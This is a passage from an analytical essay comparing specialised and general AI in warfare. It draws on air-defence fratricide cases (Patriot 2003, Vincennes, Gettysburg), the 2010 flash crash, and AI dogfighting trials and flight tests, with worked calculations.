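| A general system against a specialised program | The general system soon plays as well, or writes a program that does | The specialised program keeps its lead, or humans use it just as well |
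| Attacks on defended networks | Defences fail more and more often as models improve | Defenders with similar tools and isolated systems limit the damage |
| Repeated fights with the same opponent | The machine adapts faster and wins more each time | Opponents find blind spots and counter-measures |
| Campaigns with scarce weapons | Better planning makes up for smaller numbers | Supply and replacement rates decide the result |

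A single result can mislead in either direction. Today's general-purpose models are not superintelligences, so a defeat for one of them doesn't refute an argument about much stronger machines. A machine's victory over an unprepared army shows little about how it would do against an alert one, and Weisiger already expects the gap between advanced and backward militaries to widen. The trend in results as general models improve is more informative. If their victories spread from tasks that a computer can check within minutes to contests with hidden information, physical losses and opponents who adapt, the critics will have to concede part of their case. If they don't, the premise that better thinking carries over into winning wars will look much weaker.

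## Automatic air defence and its errors

Air defence offers the longest record for judging the claim that specialised systems are more dependable. Armed forces have let software run parts of an air defence fight, and sometimes all of it, since around 1980. These systems have faced many real attacks, and official inquiries have examined their worst mistakes in detail. Because no general-purpose AI took part in any of these cases, they show how far people can rely on a narrow system, but not whether a general one would beat it.

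### Seconds to decide

Navies automated their close-in guns early because people were too slow to fire them. The US Navy's Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, is a six-barrelled gun with its own radar. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without an order, and it hits missiles in roughly the last 1,500 metres of their flight. The task also suits a program because speed and course are usually enough to identify a threat. Almost nothing except an attacking missile flies just above the water towards a warship at several hundred metres a second.

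Interceptor missiles reach further and leave people more time, though often not much. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until late. With both heights in metres, the range in kilometres at which it comes into view is about

R = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon R is about 27.6 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds.

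Part of the 92 seconds goes on the interceptor's own flight. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least d kilometres away, using an interceptor with average speed u. While the interceptor flies that distance, the missile, at speed v, comes closer by d × v/u. The ship must therefore launch before the missile is within

r = d × (1 + v/u)

If the equipment needs m seconds to confirm the track, query the target and launch, a person has this long to decide:

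t = (R − r)/v − m

This example uses round numbers, with d at 5 kilometres, u at 900 metres a second and m at 10 seconds. Against the slower missile, r is 6.7 kilometres and t is about 60 seconds. Against a missile three times as fast, r rises to 10 kilometres and t falls to about 10 seconds. The table also shows the results if the ship is to have time for a second interceptor after a 5-second check on whether the first one hit.

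| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Left for a person, one interceptor | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Left for a person, with time for a second | 46 seconds | None |
| For a gun firing between 1,500 and 500 metres | 3.3 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

To have time for a second shot at the faster missile, the ship would have to launch its first interceptor before the missile came over the horizon. If several missiles arrive together, an officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot uses up the whole minute on six slow ones. These estimates fit experience in the Red Sea. Fortune (2024) reported that fire from Yemen's Houthi rebels sometimes left American sailors just seconds to decide. A radar aircraft overhead can add minutes because it can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon.

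Thinking faster would give a superior intelligence only a limited advantage in automatic air defence. If a fire-control program takes a tenth of a second to classify a track, an intelligence that classified it instantly would identify a missile travelling at 900 metres a second when it was 90 metres further away.

Leaving an automatic defence system off is dangerous too. In May 1987 two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx, but the crew had left it on standby.

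### From radar echo to interceptor

An automatic engagement begins with a track. Software creates the track by joining radar echoes from successive sweeps into a single moving object with a number, position, speed and heading.

The software then classifies the track by rules. The Patriot, a US Army missile battery that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles, compares the object's flight path with stored criteria for each kind of threat. MIT Technology Review describes how the computers show their conclusions as icons on the crew's screens and exchange coded signals with friendly aircraft. In this signalling system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends a radio query and a device on the aircraft answers with a code. An aircraft that doesn't answer could be an enemy with no code to send or a friendly aircraft with a broken device.

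The next step is to choose a weapon or decide not to fire. The software can predict where a ballistic missile will land and ignore one that will hit empty desert. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Americans and their allies held fire on six Iraqi missiles for this reason, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Then the system fires, either by itself or when an operator agrees, depending on the mode the crew has chosen. The interceptor follows the target with its own radar and corrects its course. The ground radar then checks whether the track has broken up or disappeared. If it hasn't, the cycle starts again.

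### What testing can establish

A task this bounded is well suited to testing. A rule might label an object a missile if it is fast, is descending, is heading for the battery and gives no IFF reply. These four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations, and engineers can test all of them. They can also try values just above and below each threshold, and replay recorded flights through the software. An authority can then certify one version of the program for stated conditions and require new tests after every change. By contrast, a hundred-word instruction to a language model, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, could take 10^400 forms, so testers can try only a sample of them.

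Testers who must rely on a sample need many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand engagements, they need 2,995 trials in a row without a failure. A system that failed once in a thousand engagements would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing that many (0.999^2995 < 0.05). Armies do not fire that many interceptors in tests, so engineers run most of the trials in simulation and use a few live firings to check the simulator. The result is therefore only as reliable as the simulation.

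Explicit rules also help people predict failures. Anyone who reads the four conditions above can see that a friendly jet whose IFF device has failed will count as a missile if it descends quickly towards a battery, but somebody has to think of that case before it happens.

### The Patriot in 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they protected, with eight certain successes and one probable one, and none of the nine did any damage. The Patriot did well at this task, which it was designed for, but nine engagements are too few to measure its reliability precisely. A system with only a 72 percent chance of stopping each missile would still stop all nine about one time in twenty.

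In the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two British Tornados were returning to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the second Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

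The error was in the software's criteria, which engineers had written to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado starting its descent matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the weapons Iraq was likely to use. The program ran as written but misidentified the aircraft, and a test with a descending Tornado and a silent IFF device would have revealed this in advance.

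*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2004) reports that the US military's investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures. The inquiry faulted their preparation, because the army had taught crews to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they saw only part of the air picture. They had not loaded the codes for the simpler kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Encrypted IFF was working at the battery, but the Tornado's IFF device had probably lost power, a fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.

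Speed mattered too. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their doctrine favoured firing early. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software classified the jet as a ballistic missile, which is surprising because no fighter flies a ballistic missile's high arc. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for a missile. Their agreement adds little confirmation if all three depended on similar software or on each other's data. The soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy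 of an NBC News report, though the military's public summary did not explain how. The role of speed is less clear than in the Tornado's case. The Defense Science Board noted that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified.

The board's most useful finding was that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that Patriots engaged nine missiles. If the software recognised every real missile and misread only one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. With 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly sorties, the same software would raise about 900 alarms, and on average fewer than one would be false. This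 is an unusual kind of distribution shift, because each missile may look just as it did in testing, but the chance that an alarm is false rises with the number of friendly aircraft relative to missiles.

The board recommended giving operators more control, which helps only if they have kept the skills to use it. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of those skills. The board also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

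### USS Vincennes, 1988

The best-known disaster in automated air defence happened on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. It fired on the order of its captain, William Rogers, rather than automatically.

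Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) puts the time from first detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute left to decide once it came within ten miles. After the attack on the Stark, his superiors had told commanders they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

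The radar data was accurate and showed the aircraft climbing. It was above 13,000 feet when the crew fired. Yet a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. The officer Rogers relied on for the air picture passed this on to him without looking at the numbers on his own console. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the crew to fit what they heard to the attack they expected.

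The equipment did contribute. An operator had aimed the IFF receiver at the airfield, and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically. The receiver picked up a military code, probably from an F-14 fighter on the ground, and the operator attached the code to the airliner. Cox (2018) describes a second problem in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history. Aegis had merged its own track of the airliner, number 4474, with one from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and kept the frigate's number, 4131. It then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards a carrier far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received an accurate report about that jet instead of the airliner. The crew might have noticed the mix-up if the ship's large displays had shown at a glance whether a contact was climbing or descending.

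The crew made mistakes that a better display would not have prevented. A sailor missed the airliner in the printed timetable, partly because of a time-zone difference and a 27-minute delay. Vincennes sent ten radio warnings on distress frequencies but none on the air traffic control channels the airline pilot was using. The captain of the Sides, whose ship had a less capable radar, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and showed no sign of a fighter's electronics, and judged it to be an airliner. He assumed Vincennes had better information and did not share his view.

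The official reviewers mostly excused Rogers. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American military officer, doubted that the altitude report alone had determined his decision, because Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching and not answering. Cox records that other captains in the area blamed Rogers's aggressiveness for creating the emergency, and that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. On either account, speed left less time for checking, but still enough to glance at the altitude figure, which would have taken a second or two.

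This case suggests that better thinking would have helped. The crew of the Vincennes already had evidence that the aircraft was a climbing airliner, but they misinterpreted it, a failure of what Boyd called orientation rather than observation. A calmer mind, human or artificial, could have interpreted the evidence correctly.

### The same faults in 2024

Both kinds of failure occurred together in the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, mistook two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at both. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and the missile aimed at the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and its data link with other forces had been failing, and that the sailors on duty did not know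 the IFF was down. The Navy later traced part of the IFF problem to software on many of its warships and spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

Investigators still blamed the captain's decision, calling it wrong given all the information he could have had. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human causes, such as too little joint training. The Gettysburg had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. But the software fault also shaped the decision, because his crew had marked the two jets as "unknown" while believing that the IFF worked.

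The ship fired its two missiles within about a minute, but stopping took longer. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order from the officer responsible.

### When two automatic systems meet

Tests of a single system cannot reveal how it will behave against another whose rules are secret. For example, on 6 May 2010 a large investor in the stock market used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to an American share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them. Their trading raised the volume, so the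 first program sold faster. CNNMoney (2010), citing the regulators' findings, reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in value.

A simplified model shows why neither program had to malfunction. Let V be the volume in one minute and B the ordinary trading that would happen anyway. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to k trades as the fast traders pass it around. The next minute's volume is then

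B + 0.09 × k × V

If k is 5, each minute's volume adds 0.45 times itself to the next, and trading settles at about 1.8 times B. If k is above 11.1, then 0.09 × k exceeds 1 and volume keeps growing. When k is 15, volume grows by at least 35 percent a minute, which is more than fourfold in five minutes. The seller's engineers could have tested their rule in a market with a low k and found nothing wrong with it.

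Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war", in which weapons would produce the same kind of feedback. Suppose two rival navies post armed drone boats near a disputed strait. One navy's software points a targeting radar at any armed craft within 10 kilometres. The other's fires at any craft that has held a targeting radar on it for five seconds. Each rule is a cautious form of self-defence. If the boats drift to within 9 kilometres of each other, one fires five seconds later, though nobody in either government has chosen to attack. If shore batteries automatically fire back at the launcher, another exchange follows before headquarters has understood the first. At the Gettysburg's pace, a cease-fire order would arrive minutes too late.

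In 2010 the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Regulators later added "circuit breakers" for individual shares, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania urges armed forces to build comparable safeguards. But no one has authority over two enemies the way an exchange has over all its traders. Each navy could limit its own boats, for instance to one shot before a human must approve another, but it would be at a disadvantage if the other navy didn't do the same.

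No flash war has happened, and markets are an imperfect guide to one because trades take effect in milliseconds, while missiles need time to fly and launchers run empty. The risk is greatest where weapons are already close together or are themselves software. It also applies to general systems. A more intelligent machine might recognise that it was facing an automatic response and hold fire, but two such machines could also react to each other in unexpected ways that are harder to trace than a 9 percent rule.

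### How far the reliability claim holds

Specialised air defences work well in the conditions they were built for. *The Eroding Shield* (2026), published by JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes American and Israeli security ties, found that US, Israeli and Arab defences had intercepted over 90 percent of the missiles and drones that Iran had fired by March 2026. That figure covers whole defence networks, including fighter aircraft and human crews, so automation accounts for only part of the result. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Iran launched so many drones at once that some still got through, and that one strike killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

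The claim weakens quickly outside those conditions. A failed radio device was enough to make a correct rule fatal. These failures were accidental, and an enemy who deliberately searches for weaknesses, as players later did against Go programs, can expect to find more.

A general system might have caught some of the errors, because they often resulted from missing context. The Tornado was following the published route and height for a return to a friendly base, which an Iraqi missile would be unlikely to do. A system that knew the procedures and the map could have raised the question. The crew had a minute, so even a system that needed ten seconds could have done this in time. It would be too slow against a fast sea-skimming missile, which leaves only ten seconds to respond, and for the gun, which has one or two. It also could not have supplied messages that never reached the battery.

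Such a checker would also make errors. Suppose it cleared 99 percent of friendly aircraft that the software had misread, but also cleared one real missile in 50. In the 2003 traffic described above, it would remove nearly all of the four false alarms and let through 0.18 missiles on average, which would be worthwhile unless the missiles carried chemical or nuclear warheads. In the heavy attack with 900 missiles, it would let through 18 and prevent less than half a false alarm, so the army would need to know which situation it faced before switching the checker on.

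## AI pilots against human pilots in dogfights

Most missiles do little to dodge air defences, but in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft in sight of each other, each side reacts to the other's moves. Boyd developed the OODA loop with this kind of fight in mind. In 2020, at least two machine-learning programs beat expert pilots in simulated dogfights, and others have since flown real fighters. All were specialised systems, so these contests test whether a narrow AI can outfight a skilled human. No one has tested how such a system would do against a general-purpose AI.

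### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, held the AlphaDogfight Trials between late 2019 and August 2020 to test whether AI could learn the basic manoeuvres of air combat. Eight teams took part, ranging from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the arena in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built it around an open-source flight simulator. Each fight was between two identical F-16s using only guns.

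Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the scoring. A cone 2 degrees wide extended from each aircraft's nose. An opponent inside the cone, and between 500 and 3,000 feet away, lost health automatically, so nobody had to pull a trigger. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

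A shot from 500 feet therefore did damage at a rate of 1 per second, and one from 1,750 feet did damage at half that rate. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had won after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

On the last day, the agent built by Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a human F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who had graduated from the US Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course and wore a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, and the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger never fired a shot.

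Five fights is a small sample, but a pilot who could win 45 percent of such fights would lose five in a row only about one time in twenty. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one exceptional program.

### How the agents learned

Heron used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives rewards for good outcomes and comes to favour the actions that earned them. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said the team had combined a standard method, proximal policy optimization, with a fairly simple reward. The method makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected, and less likely if it brought less. It also limits the size of each change, so a few lucky fights cannot wipe out what the agent has learned. The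 agent accumulated 31 years of simulated flying in about five weeks of training.

An agent that trains against one opponent may learn only that opponent's weaknesses. To avoid this, Heron set up a "league" of 100 different agents, according to Tech Monitor, which also reports that Heron used no hand-written expert rules. Janes reports that Darcey credited the victory to the agents learning everything this way, from moving the controls to choosing tactics, while other teams relied on experts' rules. Heron's agents improved quickly. A week before the first trial, they were still "not very good at flying at all", one of the company's engineers recalled in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

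Lockheed Martin's team (Pope and colleagues) gave its agent more help by adding smaller rewards for steps that usually lead to a shot, such as closing in from behind. An agent that earns points only when its nose is on the opponent may go a long time without earning any, and so learn nothing. The team trained one skill for getting behind the opponent, two for shooting, one more aggressive than the other, and another program to choose among the three ten times a second.

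Each skill ran on a neural network with a single hidden layer of 12,288 neurons. If such a network took in 50 numbers about the two aircraft, it would have fewer than a million adjustable weights, while a large language model has billions.

### Information that a real aircraft lacks

The simulator gave each agent the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation, rate of rotation and remaining health fifty times a second. Pope and colleagues note that this data had no sensor noise, and DeMay and colleagues list such perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials.

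A real pilot has to keep the other aircraft in sight during hard turns, often by looking back over a shoulder, and can lose it in the sun or behind the jet's own tail. Radar measures distance well but doesn't directly show that an opponent has begun to roll, which is often the first sign of a turn. An infrared sensor measures direction well but distance poorly. The firing cone reached only 1 degree to either side of the nose, so a 1-degree error in the measured direction could turn a hit into a miss.

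The organisers tried to make the match fairer by displaying the same information in Banger's headset. But Banger had to read gauges while flying, while the agent received the values directly as numbers. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose team came sixth, also pointed out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, so the outcome might have been different in a real aircraft (GTRI, 2020). The simulator did help Banger in one way, because a pilot in a real jet also has to endure the g-forces of each turn. DIGIT reports that the agent had to stay within the g-forces a human could withstand, so it gained no advantage from their absence.

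### Aim, risk, reaction time and judgement

The clearest evidence is for the AI's precise aiming. DeMay and colleagues attribute the result to accurate gunnery at the merge, the moment when two approaching aircraft pass each other. Justin Mock, a DARPA official who commented on the match, said the AI had "superhuman aiming ability", according to Breaking Defense.

The scoring rule rewarded this skill heavily. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 600 feet per second each, closing at 1,200 feet per second. Each is within the other's range for 2,500/1,200, or about 2.08 seconds. During that time the rate of damage rises steadily from 0 to 1 per second, averaging 0.5, for a total of 1.04. If each aircraft starts with one unit of health, an agent whose aim never slips can win on the first pass. A pilot who keeps the target in the cone for half the time does about half the damage and loses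 to that agent.

The agent's tolerance of risk made these passes possible. Air forces forbid them in training, where pilots may not come within 500 feet of each other or shoot from nearly head-on. Banger had learned to fight under these rules, which prohibited the agent's best attack. In The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020), DARPA's program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the agents "were violating routinely" both limits, and that DARPA wanted to explore such tactics.

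A program also loses nothing when its simulated aircraft is destroyed. Against other programs, Heron's agent had 213 kills and 16 losses, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It therefore lost 7 percent of these fights. A human pilot who flew the same way and faced the same odds in each fight would have about a 48 percent chance of surviving ten. An air force might accept those odds for a cheap drone, but probably not for an aircraft with a crew.

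Reaction time is harder to separate from aim. The agent could adjust its controls every 0.02 seconds, while people usually need about a quarter of a second to respond to something they see. If a target begins a 9-g turn, its sideways acceleration a is about 290 feet per second squared, and after t seconds it has moved sideways by

x = ½ × a × t²

This comes to less than an inch after 0.02 seconds, 9 feet after 0.25 seconds and 36 feet after half a second. At a range of 1,000 feet, the cone extends 17 feet to either side of its centre. A pilot who responds within a quarter of a second can keep the target inside the cone, but one who needs half a second will lose it. Fatigue, surprise or a hard-to-read display could easily add that extra quarter of a second.

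No one seems to have repeated the match with the agent slowed to human reaction speed, as DeepMind did with its StarCraft II program. A comparison by Pope and colleagues suggests that acting more often helped only a little. They replaced a positioning skill that acted 10 times a second with one that acted 50 times a second, and the agent's wins minus losses rose from 52 to 56 over 300 fights. Later versions, with more training and a third skill, reached 134. The comparison is rough because the replacement skill also had a different reward, and both versions reacted faster than a person.

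The later gains are evidence of at least limited tactical judgement. Against every opponent, choosing among several skills worked at least as well as using the best single skill, and often much better. In The War Zone, a commander of a US Navy fighter squadron pointed to the Heron agent's efficient use of energy, its sustained turns and its gunnery. In the fifth fight, Banger survived the opening passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but the agent still won.

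According to DIGIT, however, Banger changed tactics and lasted longer each time, while the rules barred the agent from learning during the match. Nobody knows whether Banger would have found a way to beat the agent in fifty fights.

### The X-62A and limits on a learned pilot

DARPA and the Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 long used to imitate the handling of other aircraft. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists Lockheed Martin and Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, among the companies involved. Machine-learning agents first flew the jet in December 2022. In September 2023 one flew it in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human, starting from defensive positions and moving on to nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Pilots sat in the X-62A as a precaution but did not have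 to take over during the dogfights.

The flights showed that a learned program could fly a dogfight safely in a real jet, but officials declined to say who won, so there is no public score to compare with the 5–0 in simulation. In May 2024, in a demonstration rather than a contest, the X-62A carried Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

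A learned controller is difficult to certify because engineers cannot read a million weights the way they can read a missile-warning rule with four conditions. Its results can also vary with the hardware. When Pope and colleagues ran the same agent on two kinds of graphics chip, its outputs differed by about one part in a million. At 50 actions a second, these differences grew until some wins became losses. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

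Engineers put a simpler program between the learned controller and the aircraft, an arrangement they call run-time assurance. This safety program predicts where each command from the learned controller would take the aircraft. If the predicted flight stays within set limits on height, separation and g-force, the command goes through. Otherwise, the safety program substitutes a recovery manoeuvre that engineers have already tested.

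For a minimum height, the calculation is short. An aircraft at speed v that pulls out of a dive at n times the force of gravity g follows an arc with a radius of roughly

r = v² / (g × (n − 1))

An aircraft pulling out of a dive at angle γ loses a height of r × (1 − cos γ) before it levels out, where r is the radius of the pull-out. At 200 metres per second and 5 g, r is about 1,020 metres, so the aircraft needs about 137 metres to recover from a 30-degree dive and 510 metres from a 60-degree one. The safety program steps in when the aircraft's height above the minimum altitude falls to the height needed to recover plus a margin. This keeps the aircraft off the ground without anyone needing to know why the learned controller chose a particular dive.

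The arrangement makes one kind of failure much less likely, but it doesn't improve poor tactics. It also has a drawback, because a 500-foot safety bubble would have forced Heron's agent to break off its head-on passes earlier. In *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, Ryan (2026) reports that the Air Force tested safety rules of this kind on the X-62A in 2026, using another developer's agent.

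### Flights in 2025 and 2026

Ryan also describes flights in which the agent had less than perfect information. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. These flights tested sensing more than fighting, because an intercept only brings an aircraft into position to attack.

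The Swedish aircraft maker Saab announced that Centaur, an AI agent built by the German company Helsing, had controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred for a fight beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab did not report a win rate, so the flights are better evidence that the software works in a modern fighter than that it beats a good pilot.

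The next American tests use ordinary fighters instead of a one-of-a-kind research aircraft. DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM, which leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use several such aircraft to develop AI for beyond-visual-range combat involving many aircraft.

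Engineers have made more progress in building uncrewed combat aircraft than in making them fight independently. The US Air Force's first two uncrewed designs for accompanying crewed jets, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. That December, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter and a radar aircraft took part, so the test involved the whole team and its data links as well as the MQ-28.

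In July 2026 Kendall, by then out of office, argued for letting machines do more of the flying and said they can sometimes outperform human operators (Stassis 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). He also named simulations and exercises as the way to build trust between crews and uncrewed aircraft (Stassis 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). AlphaDogfight supports his claim about performance for gun fights with good information. His claim about trust depends on how closely the simulator resembles war, since pilots who practise without jamming or false targets may come to trust a program that has never been tested against either.

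### Moving a policy to another aircraft

A policy is the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into actions. If it works in only one type of aircraft, an air force must train a separate one for every type it flies. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) used a simulator for missile fights beyond visual range to train a policy on the F-16 alone, then tested it in four other aircraft against the same rule-based opponent.

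Every 0.4 seconds, their policy chooses changes in heading, height and speed and decides whether to fire. A separate, conventional controller works the aircraft's control surfaces and throttle. The table gives the percentage of fights won, over 960 fights for each entry. Fights could end in a draw, so a win rate below 50 percent does not necessarily mean that the opponent won more often.

| Aircraft | F-16 policy with the aircraft's own controller | F-16 policy with the F-16's controller | Policy trained on all five, own controller | Hand-written rules |
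|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 | 8.8 |

On the four unfamiliar aircraft, the policy won an average of 45.5 percent of its fights with a suitable controller. With the F-16's controller it won only 13.2 percent, less than the 17.1 percent averaged by the hand-written rules. The policy's tactics therefore carried over to new aircraft, but it still needed a controller that could handle each one.

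The aircraft also made a large difference. Identical tactics won 80 percent of fights in the F-22 and 22 percent in the F/A-18, a wider gap than that between the learned policy and the hand-written rules on any single aircraft. Training on all five types improved results on four of them, including the F-16. Broader training therefore helped the specialist at its original task, although that training still covered only air combat. Sun and Tan had only summary results from an older experiment and do not claim that the policy would suit every aircraft.

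### When missiles replace guns

Modern fighters carry guided missiles, and pilots usually prefer to shoot from far away rather than get close enough for guns. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) left missiles out of the dogfight simulator in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because missiles could remove the need to fight at close range.

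Long-range fights unfold slowly. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) started fights with the two sides 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. At a combined speed of 600 metres per second, the aircraft would take one to three minutes to meet. The agents held each manoeuvre for about five seconds because they did better that way than when they switched more often. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. However, the opponents never adapted, and every fight took place at a constant height.

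Sun and Tan simulated a missile launched from 16 nautical miles, which took 28 seconds to reach its target with the better of two guidance methods. An agent that reacts 0.23 seconds sooner than a human gains less than 1 percent of that time. A pilot who learns of the launch 10 seconds sooner gains over forty times as much. Better radar, a warning from another aircraft or a quieter approach can therefore matter far more than quick reflexes.

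Deception also matters more at long range. If jamming makes a target appear closer than it is, an agent may fire a missile that runs out of energy before it arrives, and reacting faster would only make it waste the missile sooner. Sun and Tan acknowledge that their simulator models electronic warfare and countermeasures incompletely, so their results cannot show how well learned policies cope with a clever deceiver. General James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's programme until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of war. A system with broader knowledge might recognise some deceptions, as it might have caught the Patriot's error about the Tornado, and a long-range fight would give it time to do so.

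A small, fast, specialised program can beat expert humans in close combat, so a machine does not need general intelligence to fight at superhuman speed. If a general model took one second to answer, Heron's agent could make 50 adjustments in that time, and two approaching jets would cross nearly half of the firing range. The general model would do better by training a small program for the cockpit.

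## StarCraft II with the machine's speed capped

Heron's dogfighting agent reacted faster and aimed more steadily than Banger, so its victory does not show how well it would have done at human speed. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came closer to testing a machine at human speed in 2019 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Like Heron's agent, AlphaStar is a specialised system, and its matches tested it against people rather than a general AI.

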